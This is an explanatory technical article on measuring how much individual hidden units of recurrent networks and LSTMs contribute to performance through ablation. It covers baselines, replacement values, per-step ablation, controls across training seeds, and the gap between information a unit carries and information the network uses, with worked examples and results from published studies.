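# Attributing a Recurrent Network's Performance to Hidden Units by Ablation

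## Recurrent networks, hidden units and the predictive gap

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as the characters of a novel, one element at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. This list is the network's hidden state, and each number is a hidden unit. A trained recurrent network usually predicts better than some simple baseline, and researchers want to know which hidden units account for the difference. Their main tool is ablation. They replace a unit's activity with a value that carries no information about the current input, often zero, then run the network again and measure how much its performance drops.

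Recurrent networks dominated language modelling for much of the 2010s. Transformers now dominate it, but researchers still train recurrent networks to play puzzle games and use them as small test cases for interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

### The hidden state

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state with one equation:

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

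Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step. The matrix $W$ sets how strongly each unit's previous value affects every unit's next value, $U$ does the same for the input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. Training fixes $W$, $U$ and $b$, which then stay the same at every step while the hidden state changes.

Hidden unit $i$ is the $i$-th coordinate of this vector:

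$$h_{t,i} = \tanh\Big(\sum_j W_{ij} h_{t-1,j} + \sum_k U_{ik} x_{t,k} + b_i\Big)$$

The first sum makes attribution hard because it runs over all the hidden units. If a researcher zeroes one unit at step 1, every unit it feeds takes a different value at step 2, and the disturbance spreads through later steps.

To make a prediction, the network multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, a text with 87 distinct characters. Each input character was a vector of 87 numbers, all zero except for a single 1. The last layer of hidden units produced 87 scores, which the softmax function turned into probabilities.

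Many of the networks that researchers have ablated are of a more elaborate kind, the long short-term memory network or LSTM. It keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controls it with three gates:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and the candidate for new content, $\tilde{c}_t$, is a vector of numbers between −1 and 1. The network computes all four from $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, each with its own weights. A forget gate value of 1 keeps the cell's old content, and a value of 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network.

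Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked out what a single LSTM unit would have to do to get the verb's number right in a sentence like "the boys near the car greet the guy". At "boys", the forget gate clears the cell and the input gate lets in a value that marks the plural. Over the next words, the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, so "car" cannot overwrite the plural. The output gate opens just before the verb.

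A hidden unit in an LSTM is therefore a cell with its gates and its output, all at the same index $i$. Other units and the output layer receive only $h_{t,i}$ from it, so setting $h_{t,i}$ to zero at every step removes the unit's influence on the rest of the network, even though its cell keeps updating. Lakretz and colleagues did this to each of the 1,300 units in a two-layer network, one at a time.

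The cell state and the hidden state are not interchangeable, though. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Replacing the cell state carried over from the previous move with its average value reduced performance by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The network is a convolutional LSTM, whose units are arranged in grids that match the board. Each grid, or channel, repeats one computation at every square, so ablating a channel on a 10 × 10 board removes 100 units at once.

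A unit also feeds both the other units at the next step and the output layer. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), one experiment zeroes the targeted elements of $h_t$, while another cuts only a neuron's recurrent outputs and leaves its connections to the output layer in place. The second intervention is milder, and a unit that looks dispensable under it may still matter for the output it drives directly.

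### Three measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of cases that the network gets right. For the verb task, Lakretz and colleagues counted a sentence as right if the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one ("greet" against "greets"). Random guessing would score 50%. For the Sokoban network, the measure is solve rate, the share of levels that it completes.

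Bits per character is a loss, so lower is better. It is the average of $-\log_2 p$ over a text the network has not seen, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the character that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3. Spreading the probability evenly over 87 characters would give about 6.4 bits each time. According to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015), the measure is also the theoretical minimum number of bits per character to which a compression program could shrink the text using the network as its model. *AlphaZip* (2024) computes it as the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of characters in the original. A simple recurrent network with 1,024 hidden units reached 1.47 bits per character in *Variable Computation in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016).

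The choice of measure can determine whether an ablation appears to have any effect. Suppose a network gives the correct verb form 90% of the probability shared between the two forms, and ablating a unit lowers this to 60%. Accuracy does not change, because the correct form is still the more probable one, but the loss on that choice rises from 0.15 bits to 0.74.

### The gap depends on the reference

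Write $N$ for the set of all hidden units and $S$ for any subset of them. In a keep-only test, researchers ablate every unit outside $S$ and measure what remains. The value of $S$ is the improvement over some reference performance:

$$v(S) = L_{\text{ref}} - L(S)$$

where $L(S)$ is the loss with only the units in $S$ intact. For accuracy or solve rate, where higher is better, the subtraction goes the other way round. The predictive gap is $v(N)$, the improvement of the intact network. The recovered share of a set is $v(S)/v(N)$, the fraction of the gap that remains when only that set is left. A share of 0.9 for ten units means that those ten, with all the others ablated, keep 90% of the network's advantage.

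In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) define a similar function, the performance of a network with only the units in $S$, but don't subtract a reference. Subtracting a reference shifts every value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between sets, but it greatly affects a recovered share because the gap is the denominator.

How much the gap can move is plain from an older experiment. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, tested LSTMs on number agreement, both in real sentences and in grammatical nonsense that they made by swapping the content words for random ones. They also ran simpler models on the same sentences: a word-frequency model that always picks the commoner of the two forms, a 5-gram model that works from counts of short word sequences, and an LSTM that saw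 only five words at a time. On the English sentences the full LSTM scored 81.0% on the real ones and 74.1% on the nonsense, which gives these gaps in percentage points:

| Reference | Gap, real sentences | Gap, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance (50%) | 31.0 | 24.1 |
| Word-frequency model | 15.1 | 31.6 |
| 5-gram model | 17.6 | 30.7 |
| Five-word LSTM | 10.8 | 15.9 |

Measured from chance, the network has more to explain on real sentences. Measured from word frequency, it has twice as much to explain on nonsense. The reason is that the word-frequency model scored 65.9% on the real sentences but only 42.5% on the nonsense, where the commoner form was more often than not the wrong one. So a reference can lie below chance. (The English test had just 41 real sentences, so each is worth more than two points and the smaller differences between rows should not bear much weight.)

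Character prediction gives an even wider spread. On *War and Peace*, Karpathy and colleagues measured a loss of 2.399 for a model that sees only the previous character, 1.195 for one that sees the previous 20, and 1.077 for their best recurrent network. The recurrent network's gap is 1.322 against the first model and 0.118 against the second, so the choice of baseline changes the gap by a factor of eleven.

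These two gaps also measure different things. The large one includes everything the network learned about spelling and common words. The small one is closer to what the network gains by using context from more than 20 characters back, but it is a net figure. The same experiments found that short-range models could have corrected about 18% of the best LSTM's errors, so the recurrent network does not simply contain a 20-character model and add to it. An external baseline is useful for judging a network's overall performance, but it is an awkward starting point for dividing credit among hidden units because no set of units in the network corresponds to it.

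The alternative is to take the reference from the network itself, with every hidden unit ablated. Then $L_{\text{ref}} = L(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty set, and $v(\varnothing) = 0$ by definition. With any other reference, $v(\varnothing)$ is zero only by coincidence. This matters because restoring all the units to the fully ablated network adds $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, which equals the gap only if $v(\varnothing)$ is zero.

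In the all-ablated reference, every hidden unit is set to zero. A language model in this state has only the constant offsets of its output layer, so it gives the same probabilities whatever it has read. On the verb task it would pick the same form of a given verb every time. If each verb appears equally often in the singular and the plural, it scores exactly 50%, the same as chance. On singular sentences alone it could score anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which forms the offsets favour. Training also did not prepare the network to run in this state, so it may do worse than a trivial predictor and overstate the gap. This problem hardly arises in the Sokoban network, where replacing the whole carried-over hidden state with its average brings the solve rate to zero. The gap from that reference is therefore the intact network's entire solve rate.

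### A network with four units

Suppose a character-level network has four hidden units, A, B, C and D. Its loss is 2.5 bits per character with all four ablated, which is the reference, and 1.5 bits with all four intact. The predictive gap is the difference, 1.0 bit.

Units A and B are copies of each other, and either one alone supplies 0.6 bit of improvement. Having both adds nothing further. Units C and D supply 0.4 bit, but only when both are intact. The rule for any set is

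$$v(S) = 0.6 \cdot [\text{A or B in } S] + 0.4 \cdot [\text{C and D both in } S]$$

where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

| Units left intact | Loss (bits per character) | v(S) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| A | 1.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| A, B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| C | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |
| C, D | 2.1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| A, B, C | 1.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
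| A, C, D | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| A, B, C, D | 1.5 | 1.0 | 100% |

The first pair is redundant and the second is synergistic. Real units rarely fit either case exactly, but both patterns are enough to make simple ways of assigning credit give different results.

If researchers instead measure the same network against a short-range statistical model that reaches 2.0 bits on the same text, the gap shrinks to 0.5 bit. Unit A alone still brings the loss to 1.9 bits, but that is now an improvement of 0.1 bit and a recovered share of 20%. C and D together have a value of −0.1 bit, which makes them look harmful, and the empty set has a value of −0.5 bit.

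### Concentrated and distributed contributions

A contribution pattern is concentrated when a few units account for most of the gap, and distributed when many units each account for a small part of it. Most real cases lie somewhere between, and Dixit and colleagues put a number on the position. They take each unit's contribution $c_i$ (how to obtain one is a separate problem), square it, and divide by the sum of all the squares to get a fraction $p_i$. Their index is the entropy of these fractions divided by its largest possible value:

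$$D = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

where $n$ is the number of units. It is 0 if one unit does everything and 1 if all contribute equally. If 4 units out of 100 share the work evenly and the rest do nothing, it is 0.30. Because of the squaring, a unit that does harm counts as much as one that helps by the same amount.

If two units account for most of the predictive gap, a researcher can study their gates and weights and hope to explain most of the network's behaviour. Even a tiny network can be hard to understand when the gap is spread across many units. *AlgZoo*, a set of small models that the Alignment Research Center released in January 2026, includes a recurrent network with 16 hidden units and 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of ten with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers do not consider this network understood. They could describe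 what five of the units compute, but most of the other eleven are more densely connected.

A concentrated pattern helps with pruning, which means removing units to make a network smaller or faster. *Learning to Skip Ineffectual Recurrent Computations in LSTMs* (2018) trains LSTMs so that the parts of the hidden state that do not help prediction can be skipped. Concentration can also make a network less robust, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows in feedforward networks, which have no hidden state to carry forward. A concentrated network trained on modular addition kept its test accuracy above 0.9 until 62% of its neurons were removed, compared with 20% for a distributed one, because many of the concentrated network's neurons were nearly unused. The distributed network was more robust when neurons were removed at random or when the most damaging one was removed at each step.

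Engineers trying to repair a network face the same issue. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes work on translation networks in which researchers found neurons that were active for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. They changed the tense of the output by setting those neurons' values by hand. An edit like that needs a small set of units. If the behaviour is spread over dozens, the engineer has to change many units together, and each of them may also affect other behaviours.

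## Removing one unit and measuring the loss

The simplest way to attribute a recurrent network's performance is to ablate its hidden units one at a time:

1. Run the intact network on sequences it did not see in training and record its loss, $L(N)$.
2. Pick a unit $i$ and a replacement value, such as zero.
3. Run the network again on the same sequences. At every step, compute the hidden state as usual, overwrite its $i$-th coordinate with the replacement value, and pass the altered state both to the output layer and to the next step.
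4. Record the new loss and subtract $L(N)$.
5. Restore the unit and move on to the next one.

The weights never change, and a network with $n$ hidden units takes $n+1$ runs. For a simple recurrent network with zero as the replacement, the altered update is

$$\tilde h_t = m \odot \tanh(W \tilde h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

where $m$ is a vector of ones with a single zero at position $i$. Because the altered state also appears on the right-hand side, the measured loss includes the knock-on effects on all the other units.

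The difference in step 4 is the unit's leave-one-out drop:

$$\text{drop}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = L(N \setminus \{i\}) - L(N)$$

The add-one-in gain starts from the other end. Researchers ablate every hidden unit, restore only unit $i$, and measure the improvement:

$$\text{gain}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing) = L(\varnothing) - L(\{i\})$$

The reference performance cancels out of both formulas, so the choice of baseline does not affect a drop or a gain. It matters only when the drop or gain is divided by the predictive gap, which the choice of baseline can change by a factor of eleven.

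On the four-unit network, where A and B are copies and C and D work only together, the two measures give these values in bits per character:

| Unit | Leave-one-out drop | Add-one-in gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Ablating A does not reduce performance because B still supplies the 0.6 bit. Ablating C lowers it by 0.4 bit because D is useless without C. A researcher would therefore attribute all of the performance to C and D after measuring only drops, but to A and B after measuring only gains.

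Neither column sums to the predictive gap of 1.0 bit. The drops omit the 0.6 bit from A and B and count the 0.4 bit from C and D twice. The gains count the 0.6 bit twice and omit the 0.4 bit. Ablating pairs of units would reveal the problem. Shapley values, which average each unit's gain over every order of restoring the units, would sum to 1.0 bit.

Recurrence also makes the add-one-in gain a worse measure of a unit's importance. With every other unit at zero, the restored unit receives only the current input and its own previous value. If in the intact network it combines what other units have stored, it now has nothing to combine, and its gain will be small however important it is.

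The drop in performance from removing a single unit can be just as uninformative in a trained network. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports lesions in a state space model, a recurrent network whose hidden state follows a linear update, on a stimulus discrimination task. No single lesion significantly reduced accuracy. When the researchers removed units cumulatively, accuracy stayed high through roughly the first 20 units from one end of the list but fell immediately when they started from the other end. A network can therefore depend heavily on a group of units even when removing any one of them barely changes its accuracy.

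### What to put in the unit's place

Zero is only one possible replacement value, and each alternative answers a slightly different question.

| Replacement | Question | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the unit were silent? | Units whose usual value is far from zero |
| Mean over many inputs | What if the unit kept its average contribution but stopped responding to the input? | Units that alternate between two values and are rarely near the average |
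| Value from another input (resampling) | What if the unit responded to the wrong input? | Units whose wrong values push the network towards wrong answers |
| Optimised constant | How well could the rest of the network do without the unit's information? | Sets of units, since the best constants change with the set |

The choice of replacement value matters because the replacement can itself raise the loss. Suppose a tanh unit stays between 0.88 and 0.92 whatever the input. It carries almost no information, and training has fitted the other weights to its nearly constant contribution. Setting it to zero changes the input of every unit it feeds by about 0.9 times the connecting weight, at every step. The loss may rise sharply even though the network has lost almost no information, whereas holding the unit at 0.9 would change very little.

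A different problem with resampling is that it can raise the loss more than setting the unit to zero, even when both remove the same information. Suppose a unit sits at +0.9 after a plural subject and −0.9 after a singular one, and the network gives 90% probability to the verb form that matches the unit's sign. The intact loss on this choice is 0.15 bits. If the unit is set to zero, which is also its mean when both kinds of sentence are equally common, the two forms get 50% each and the loss is 1 bit. If its value comes from a random other sentence, the unit has the correct sign half the time, with a loss of 0.15 bits, and the wrong sign half the time, with a loss of 3.32 bits, for an average of 1.74 bits. The leave-one-out drop is therefore 0.85 bits with zero and 1.58 bits with resampling.

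In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, built a method around this distinction. They called the loss of information deletion and the insertion of misleading information spoofing. Spoofing can make a model treat one input as if it were another, or put it in a state that never came up in training. What researchers usually want to know, they argued, is how well the model could have done without the component, and that calls for the replacement that does the least damage:

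$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\,L(M_a(X),\, M(X))\,\big]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output on input $X$, and $M_a(X)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$. The loss in this formula measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's predictions, not from the correct answers.

The proof that no other uninformative replacement does better is short. Any replacement that ignores the input, even a random one, amounts to picking a constant by some rule, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of different constants. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. It follows that any extra loss under zero, mean or resampling ablation comes from spoofing, because the optimal constant gives away no more about the input than they do. (Some spoofing may remain even at the optimum, if every possible value misleads the network a little.)

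Li and Janson tested attention heads and processing blocks in GPT-2 small, a transformer, on sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Most of the loss measured with the standard methods therefore came from the replacement value.

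The argument carries over to a recurrent network, except that a unit has a value at every step, so the optimum is a series of constants, one for each step. A single constant for the entire sequence is easier to fit, but resampled values could in principle do better, for example if the unit's value always rises towards the end of a sequence. Fitting also takes more computation for groups of units, because the best constant for each unit depends on which others are removed. Li and Janson considered it intractable to refit the constants for every candidate set.

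Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, also separated lost information from added noise. They ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, another transformer. Next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 48% when they set each neuron to zero, to 50% when they used its mean, and to 51% when they used its most common value. It fell to between 18% and 27% when they used values from random inputs.

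Setting a unit to a value it often takes can still produce an abnormal hidden state, because that value may never occur together with the current values of the other units. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric proof. If a network's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both normal states. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same happens for almost every shape other than a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

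According to Grant and colleagues, such states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computation, but harmful if they activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Changing hidden unit $i$ by $\delta$ changes the next step's inputs by $\delta$ times column $i$ of $W$, which is zero only if the unit has no outgoing recurrent connections. The nonlinearity may still absorb the change, but otherwise the abnormal state feeds back into the network at every later step.

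Recent comparisons of zero and mean ablation come from transformers, and their results differ on how much the choice matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated sets of components in five language models on six tasks. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for sets of attention heads and processing blocks and at 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons, and the paper's conclusions held with either method. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied models that score chatbot responses. They used zero ablation because mean ablation gave much more variable results across those models. That is a reasonable practical choice, but less variable results aren't necessarily more accurate.

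Zero and mean ablation probably disagree because some units' average activations are far from zero. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five language models whose average activations were almost exactly zero. For those models, the two methods are nearly the same intervention. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

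Setting a hidden unit to zero differs from setting it to its mean unless that mean is zero. A researcher can check whether the two methods differ by recording each unit's mean before ablating anything. In a tanh network, the mean can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Some recurrent networks instead use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Any ReLU unit that is ever active has a mean above zero, so the two methods always differ for it.

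### Ablating at every step or at one step

Ablating a recurrent network also requires choosing when to ablate, a choice that doesn't arise in feedforward networks. Researchers usually ablate a unit at every time step, which shows what it contributes over the whole sequence, including anything it does repeatedly. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), for example, removed part of the hidden state at each time step, let the network continue from what remained, and measured accuracy on 500 new trials per task.

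Ablating a unit at a single step $\tau$ shows whether its contribution matters at that step. For the sentence "the boys near the car greet the guy", a unit that stores the plural should be critical from "boys" until the verb and dispensable afterwards. Ablating it at each word in turn would show that window. Testing every unit at every step takes one run for each combination. Researchers have used one-step ablation on the Sokoban network.

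A small effect at one step doesn't mean a small effect overall, because a recurrent network may repair a brief disturbance. The networks in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* track position by adding up speed. When the researchers changed the speed input for a single step, the internal position estimate went wrong but returned to its expected value one step later. A unit that contributes to such repairs could look unimportant in a one-step test on undisturbed input, yet errors could still accumulate if it were removed throughout.

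In an LSTM, setting $h_{t,i}$ to zero for one step leaves the cell state $c_{t,i}$ in place, so the unit can output its stored content again at the next step. To erase that content, researchers have to overwrite the cell state. A simple recurrent network has no separate cell state, so overwriting $h_{t,i}$ once destroys whatever only that unit was storing.

### The recurrent path and the path to the output

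Hidden unit $i$ affects predictions by two routes that run through different weights. Column $i$ of $V$, the matrix that turns the hidden state into output scores, carries the unit's value directly to the current prediction. Column $i$ of the recurrent matrix $W$ carries it to the next hidden state. Researchers can therefore cut either route separately, whereas overwriting $h_{t,i}$ cuts both.

Zeroing only the column of $V$ leaves the hidden states unchanged, provided the outputs don't influence later inputs, so researchers can reuse saved states and skip the recurrent computation. Zeroing only the column of $W$ removes the unit's influence on later hidden states, including its own later values, but keeps its direct contribution to the output. The losses from these two partial ablations need not add up to the loss from the full ablation.

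The position-tracking study uses the recurrent cut to score single neurons. Its main example is a simple recurrent network of 512 ReLU neurons that controls an agent on a track 200 units long. The agent earns a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105. In half of the training trials, nothing marks this zone, so the agent must rely on the network's estimate of position.

The researchers fed the network a prepared input sequence with speed fixed at 1. They applied the recurrent cut to one neuron for the entire trial and computed the probability of stopping at each position. The neuron's displacement score is how far the peak of this probability curve moved. They repeated this for all 512 neurons.

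The prepared inputs separate the neuron's effect on the computation from the effect of changed inputs. Whenever the network controls an agent, an ablated agent that stops in a different place also receives different inputs afterwards, so a fall in reward would reflect both effects. Keeping the output connections means the neuron can still contribute directly to the decision to stop, so a shifted peak has to come from its influence on later hidden states.

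However, a displacement score does not measure the leave-one-out drop in performance. The reward zone is 10 units wide, so a neuron could shift the peak by 3 units without reducing the agent's reward.

To test the ranking, the researchers zeroed the highest-scoring neurons, which removes both routes. They also tried multiplying the neurons' outputs by a constant, such as 0.3 or 2.25. Manipulating at most ten of the 512 neurons (fewer than 2%) was enough to shift the stopping position predictably.

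The study also includes a check for whether an intervention hurts performance by pushing the network into an abnormal state. Suppressing one pattern of activity spread across many neurons reduced performance on unmarked trials by 93%, but the network's activity stayed within its normal range, so a general breakdown does not explain the loss. Increasing every recurrent weight by 10% also reduced reward, to 12.8%, but it pushed activity far outside the normal range.

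### Random units and repeated training

Ablating almost any group of units does some harm, so the drop from a chosen group means little until researchers compare it with the drop from a random group of the same size. The position-tracking study did this with five random draws. The difference between the two drops can be small. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the 1% of units that responded most strongly to a grammatical contrast lowered performance by 7.9% on average, while mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.8%.

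Li and Subramani compare ablating the chosen set with ablating a control set drawn from outside it and matched in size and mix of component types. Their measure is the difference in accuracy between the two ablations, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. For a recurrent network, the obvious control is the same number of hidden units from the same layer. It would also make sense to match their average activity, since zeroing a unit that is nearly always inactive barely changes the network.

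When researchers ablate one unit at a time, all the other units serve as the control group. But with many units, a large drop can occur by chance. If a network has 1,300 units, none of which matters, and the noise in each measured drop is independent and roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the largest drop will be about 3 points. Researchers can avoid mistaking this noise for an effect by choosing units on one set of sequences and measuring their drops on another. The study of syntactic agreement used 500 sentence pairs for selection and another 500 for testing.

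None of these controls tests whether a result holds beyond one trained network, which requires training several networks from different random starting weights. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) shows how much the starting weights can matter. The researchers trained 20 recurrent spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, with a group of units modelled on Von Economo neurons, a type of brain cell. When they zeroed that group's weights, accuracy was essentially unchanged in 16 networks, fell by between 0.007 and 0.021 in three, and fell from 0.989 to 0.620 in one.

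The average drop was 0.021, but the one collapse accounts for nearly nine tenths of it, so the average describes only a few of the networks well. If the researchers had trained a single network, they would most likely have concluded that the group does nothing, with a 1 in 20 chance of concluding that it is vital.

Other results are more stable. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) trained ten further copies of a model that repeats words. In every copy, only 2 to 4 units affected performance by more than 20% when ablated, and ablating the most important one produced errors that depended on word length. That unit was number 49 in the original model, but the number has no meaning in another copy, because reordering a network's hidden units along with their weights leaves its behaviour unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare networks by how many units matter and what kinds of error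 follow from ablating them, but not by the units' indices.

### What the trained network relies on and what the task needs

The drop in performance after removing one unit from a trained network doesn't show whether a network could have learned the task without that unit, because the remaining weights were trained with it present.

*Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes a recurrent network trained together with an added module modelled on the cerebellum. Ablating the module reduced accuracy on a parity task, which asks whether a count is odd or even, by an average of 0.45, to near chance. The paper calls the module necessary for performance, but also notes that the recurrent part fails on its own "once trained with" it. The ablation supports only the second, narrower claim, because a recurrent network trained without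 the module might have found another solution.

Ablating a trained network can't detect a contribution that a unit made only during training. The Von Economo study argues that its special units make learning more reliable, but in 16 of its 20 networks those units were dispensable by the end of training.

To find out whether a task needs part of a network, researchers have to train a new network without that part. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared this method with ablation for sequence labelling. The networks were convolutional rather than recurrent, so they label each position from a window of nearby positions and carry no hidden state forward. When Tian removed the blocks that widen this window from networks already trained on human genetic data, accuracy fell by 0.292. Networks trained from scratch without the blocks were only 0.018 less accurate than the full ones, so ablation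 had overstated the blocks' importance by a factor of 16.

A side effect of the removal explained the result. Each block included a normalisation layer, which rescales values using statistics computed over the whole sequence and so gives every position a rough summary of the entire input. Ablating the blocks removed part of that summary as well as the wider window. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from its remaining normalisation layers.

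Tian confirmed this on simulated data by changing only the normalisation. With statistics from the whole sequence, ablation lowered performance by 0.41 and retraining by 0.05. With statistics from each position separately, the figures were 0.44 and 0.37. Each result averages only three training seeds, and the ablation figure for the human data varied by 0.07 between seeds, so the exact ratio is uncertain, although a difference this large is not in doubt.

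The factor of 16 is specific to that architecture and can't be assumed for recurrent networks. The general problem still applies, because a hidden unit may also have secondary functions, such as keeping other units within their normal range, that a retrained network would perform in another way.

Comparing individual hidden units requires ablating them in a trained network rather than retraining without them, because the units in a layer are interchangeable before training. Retraining a 512-unit network without unit 37 or without unit 200 means training the same 511-unit network, so every unit would get the same score apart from random variation between training runs. Retraining can still show whether a task needs a module or a layer of a certain size.

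## Units that carry information and units the network needs

Ablation gets expensive in large networks. With 4,096 hidden units, testing every pair would take about 8.4 million runs. Many researchers have therefore started from what units respond to, because a single pass over the test sequences records that for all of them at once. This work supports three different claims about a unit:

- It is readable if its value alone reveals some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural.
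- It is selective if it responds much more strongly to one kind of input than to others.
- It is needed if the network performs worse without it.

A unit can be readable and selective without being needed. For example, a network that has to choose between "greet" and "greets" might store the subject's number in unit Q and copy it to unit P. P's activation is then 0.9 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, so a threshold at 0.45 identifies the number without error, and P is as selective as a unit can be. But if all of P's outgoing weights are zero, its value reaches no other unit or output, and its leave-one-out drop is exactly zero.

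A network can also need a unit that carries no information on its own. Suppose the network instead stores the subject's number in whether units C and D have the same sign, and each unit is positive half the time for both singular and plural subjects. C alone doesn't help predict the number, but ablating C destroys the information.

A drop of zero can also come from redundancy, as it did for the copied units A and B in the four-unit network. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example from a non-recurrent language model. Ablating a readable unit in that model changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats (about 0.0014 bits) because training had spread the same feature over many units.

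### Information that the task does not need

Trained recurrent networks contain information they don't need for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained bidirectional LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then trained a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict tense from the network's final hidden state.

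The probe identified tense correctly 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses, it was correct 80.4% of the time. The probe could therefore read tense almost as accurately when tense had been useless in training.

Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In networks trained on the full task, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0% when the word vectors started from random values.

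These probes read the whole hidden state. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked individual units and found the same gap between encoded and used information. They also warned against judging a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it, because a good probe can do well with a poor ranking. A probe can also memorise words. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word a random label and measured how much better the probe did on the real property than on the random labels. This check strengthens the claim that a property can be read from the hidden state, but it doesn't show that the network uses the property.

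### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the best-known readable unit in a recurrent network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 hidden units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text (usually one character in English), and it reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte.

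To classify film reviews as positive or negative, they ran each review through the network, took the final cell state, and trained a logistic regression classifier on its 4,096 values. The classifier's weights pointed to one unit in particular. On the IMDB film reviews, the two versions of the classifier scored almost the same:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sentiment unit alone | 92.30% |
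| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |

If guessing scores 50%, the single unit keeps 98.6% of the classifier's improvement over guessing. This score measures how well the unit sorts reviews, a task the network never trained on, so it isn't a recovered share of the language model's gap in predicting bytes. The other 4,095 units were also running while the network read each review, and they helped produce the sentiment unit's final value. A keep-only test would have ablated them during reading.

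The two scores show that the other units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit. That would be true even if the other units held several copies of the same information. The scores therefore don't establish Radford and colleagues' conclusion that this one unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by deleting the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs. They used the original network's weights and trained new classifiers on four sets of reviews, with these accuracies in per cent:

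| Classifier inputs | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

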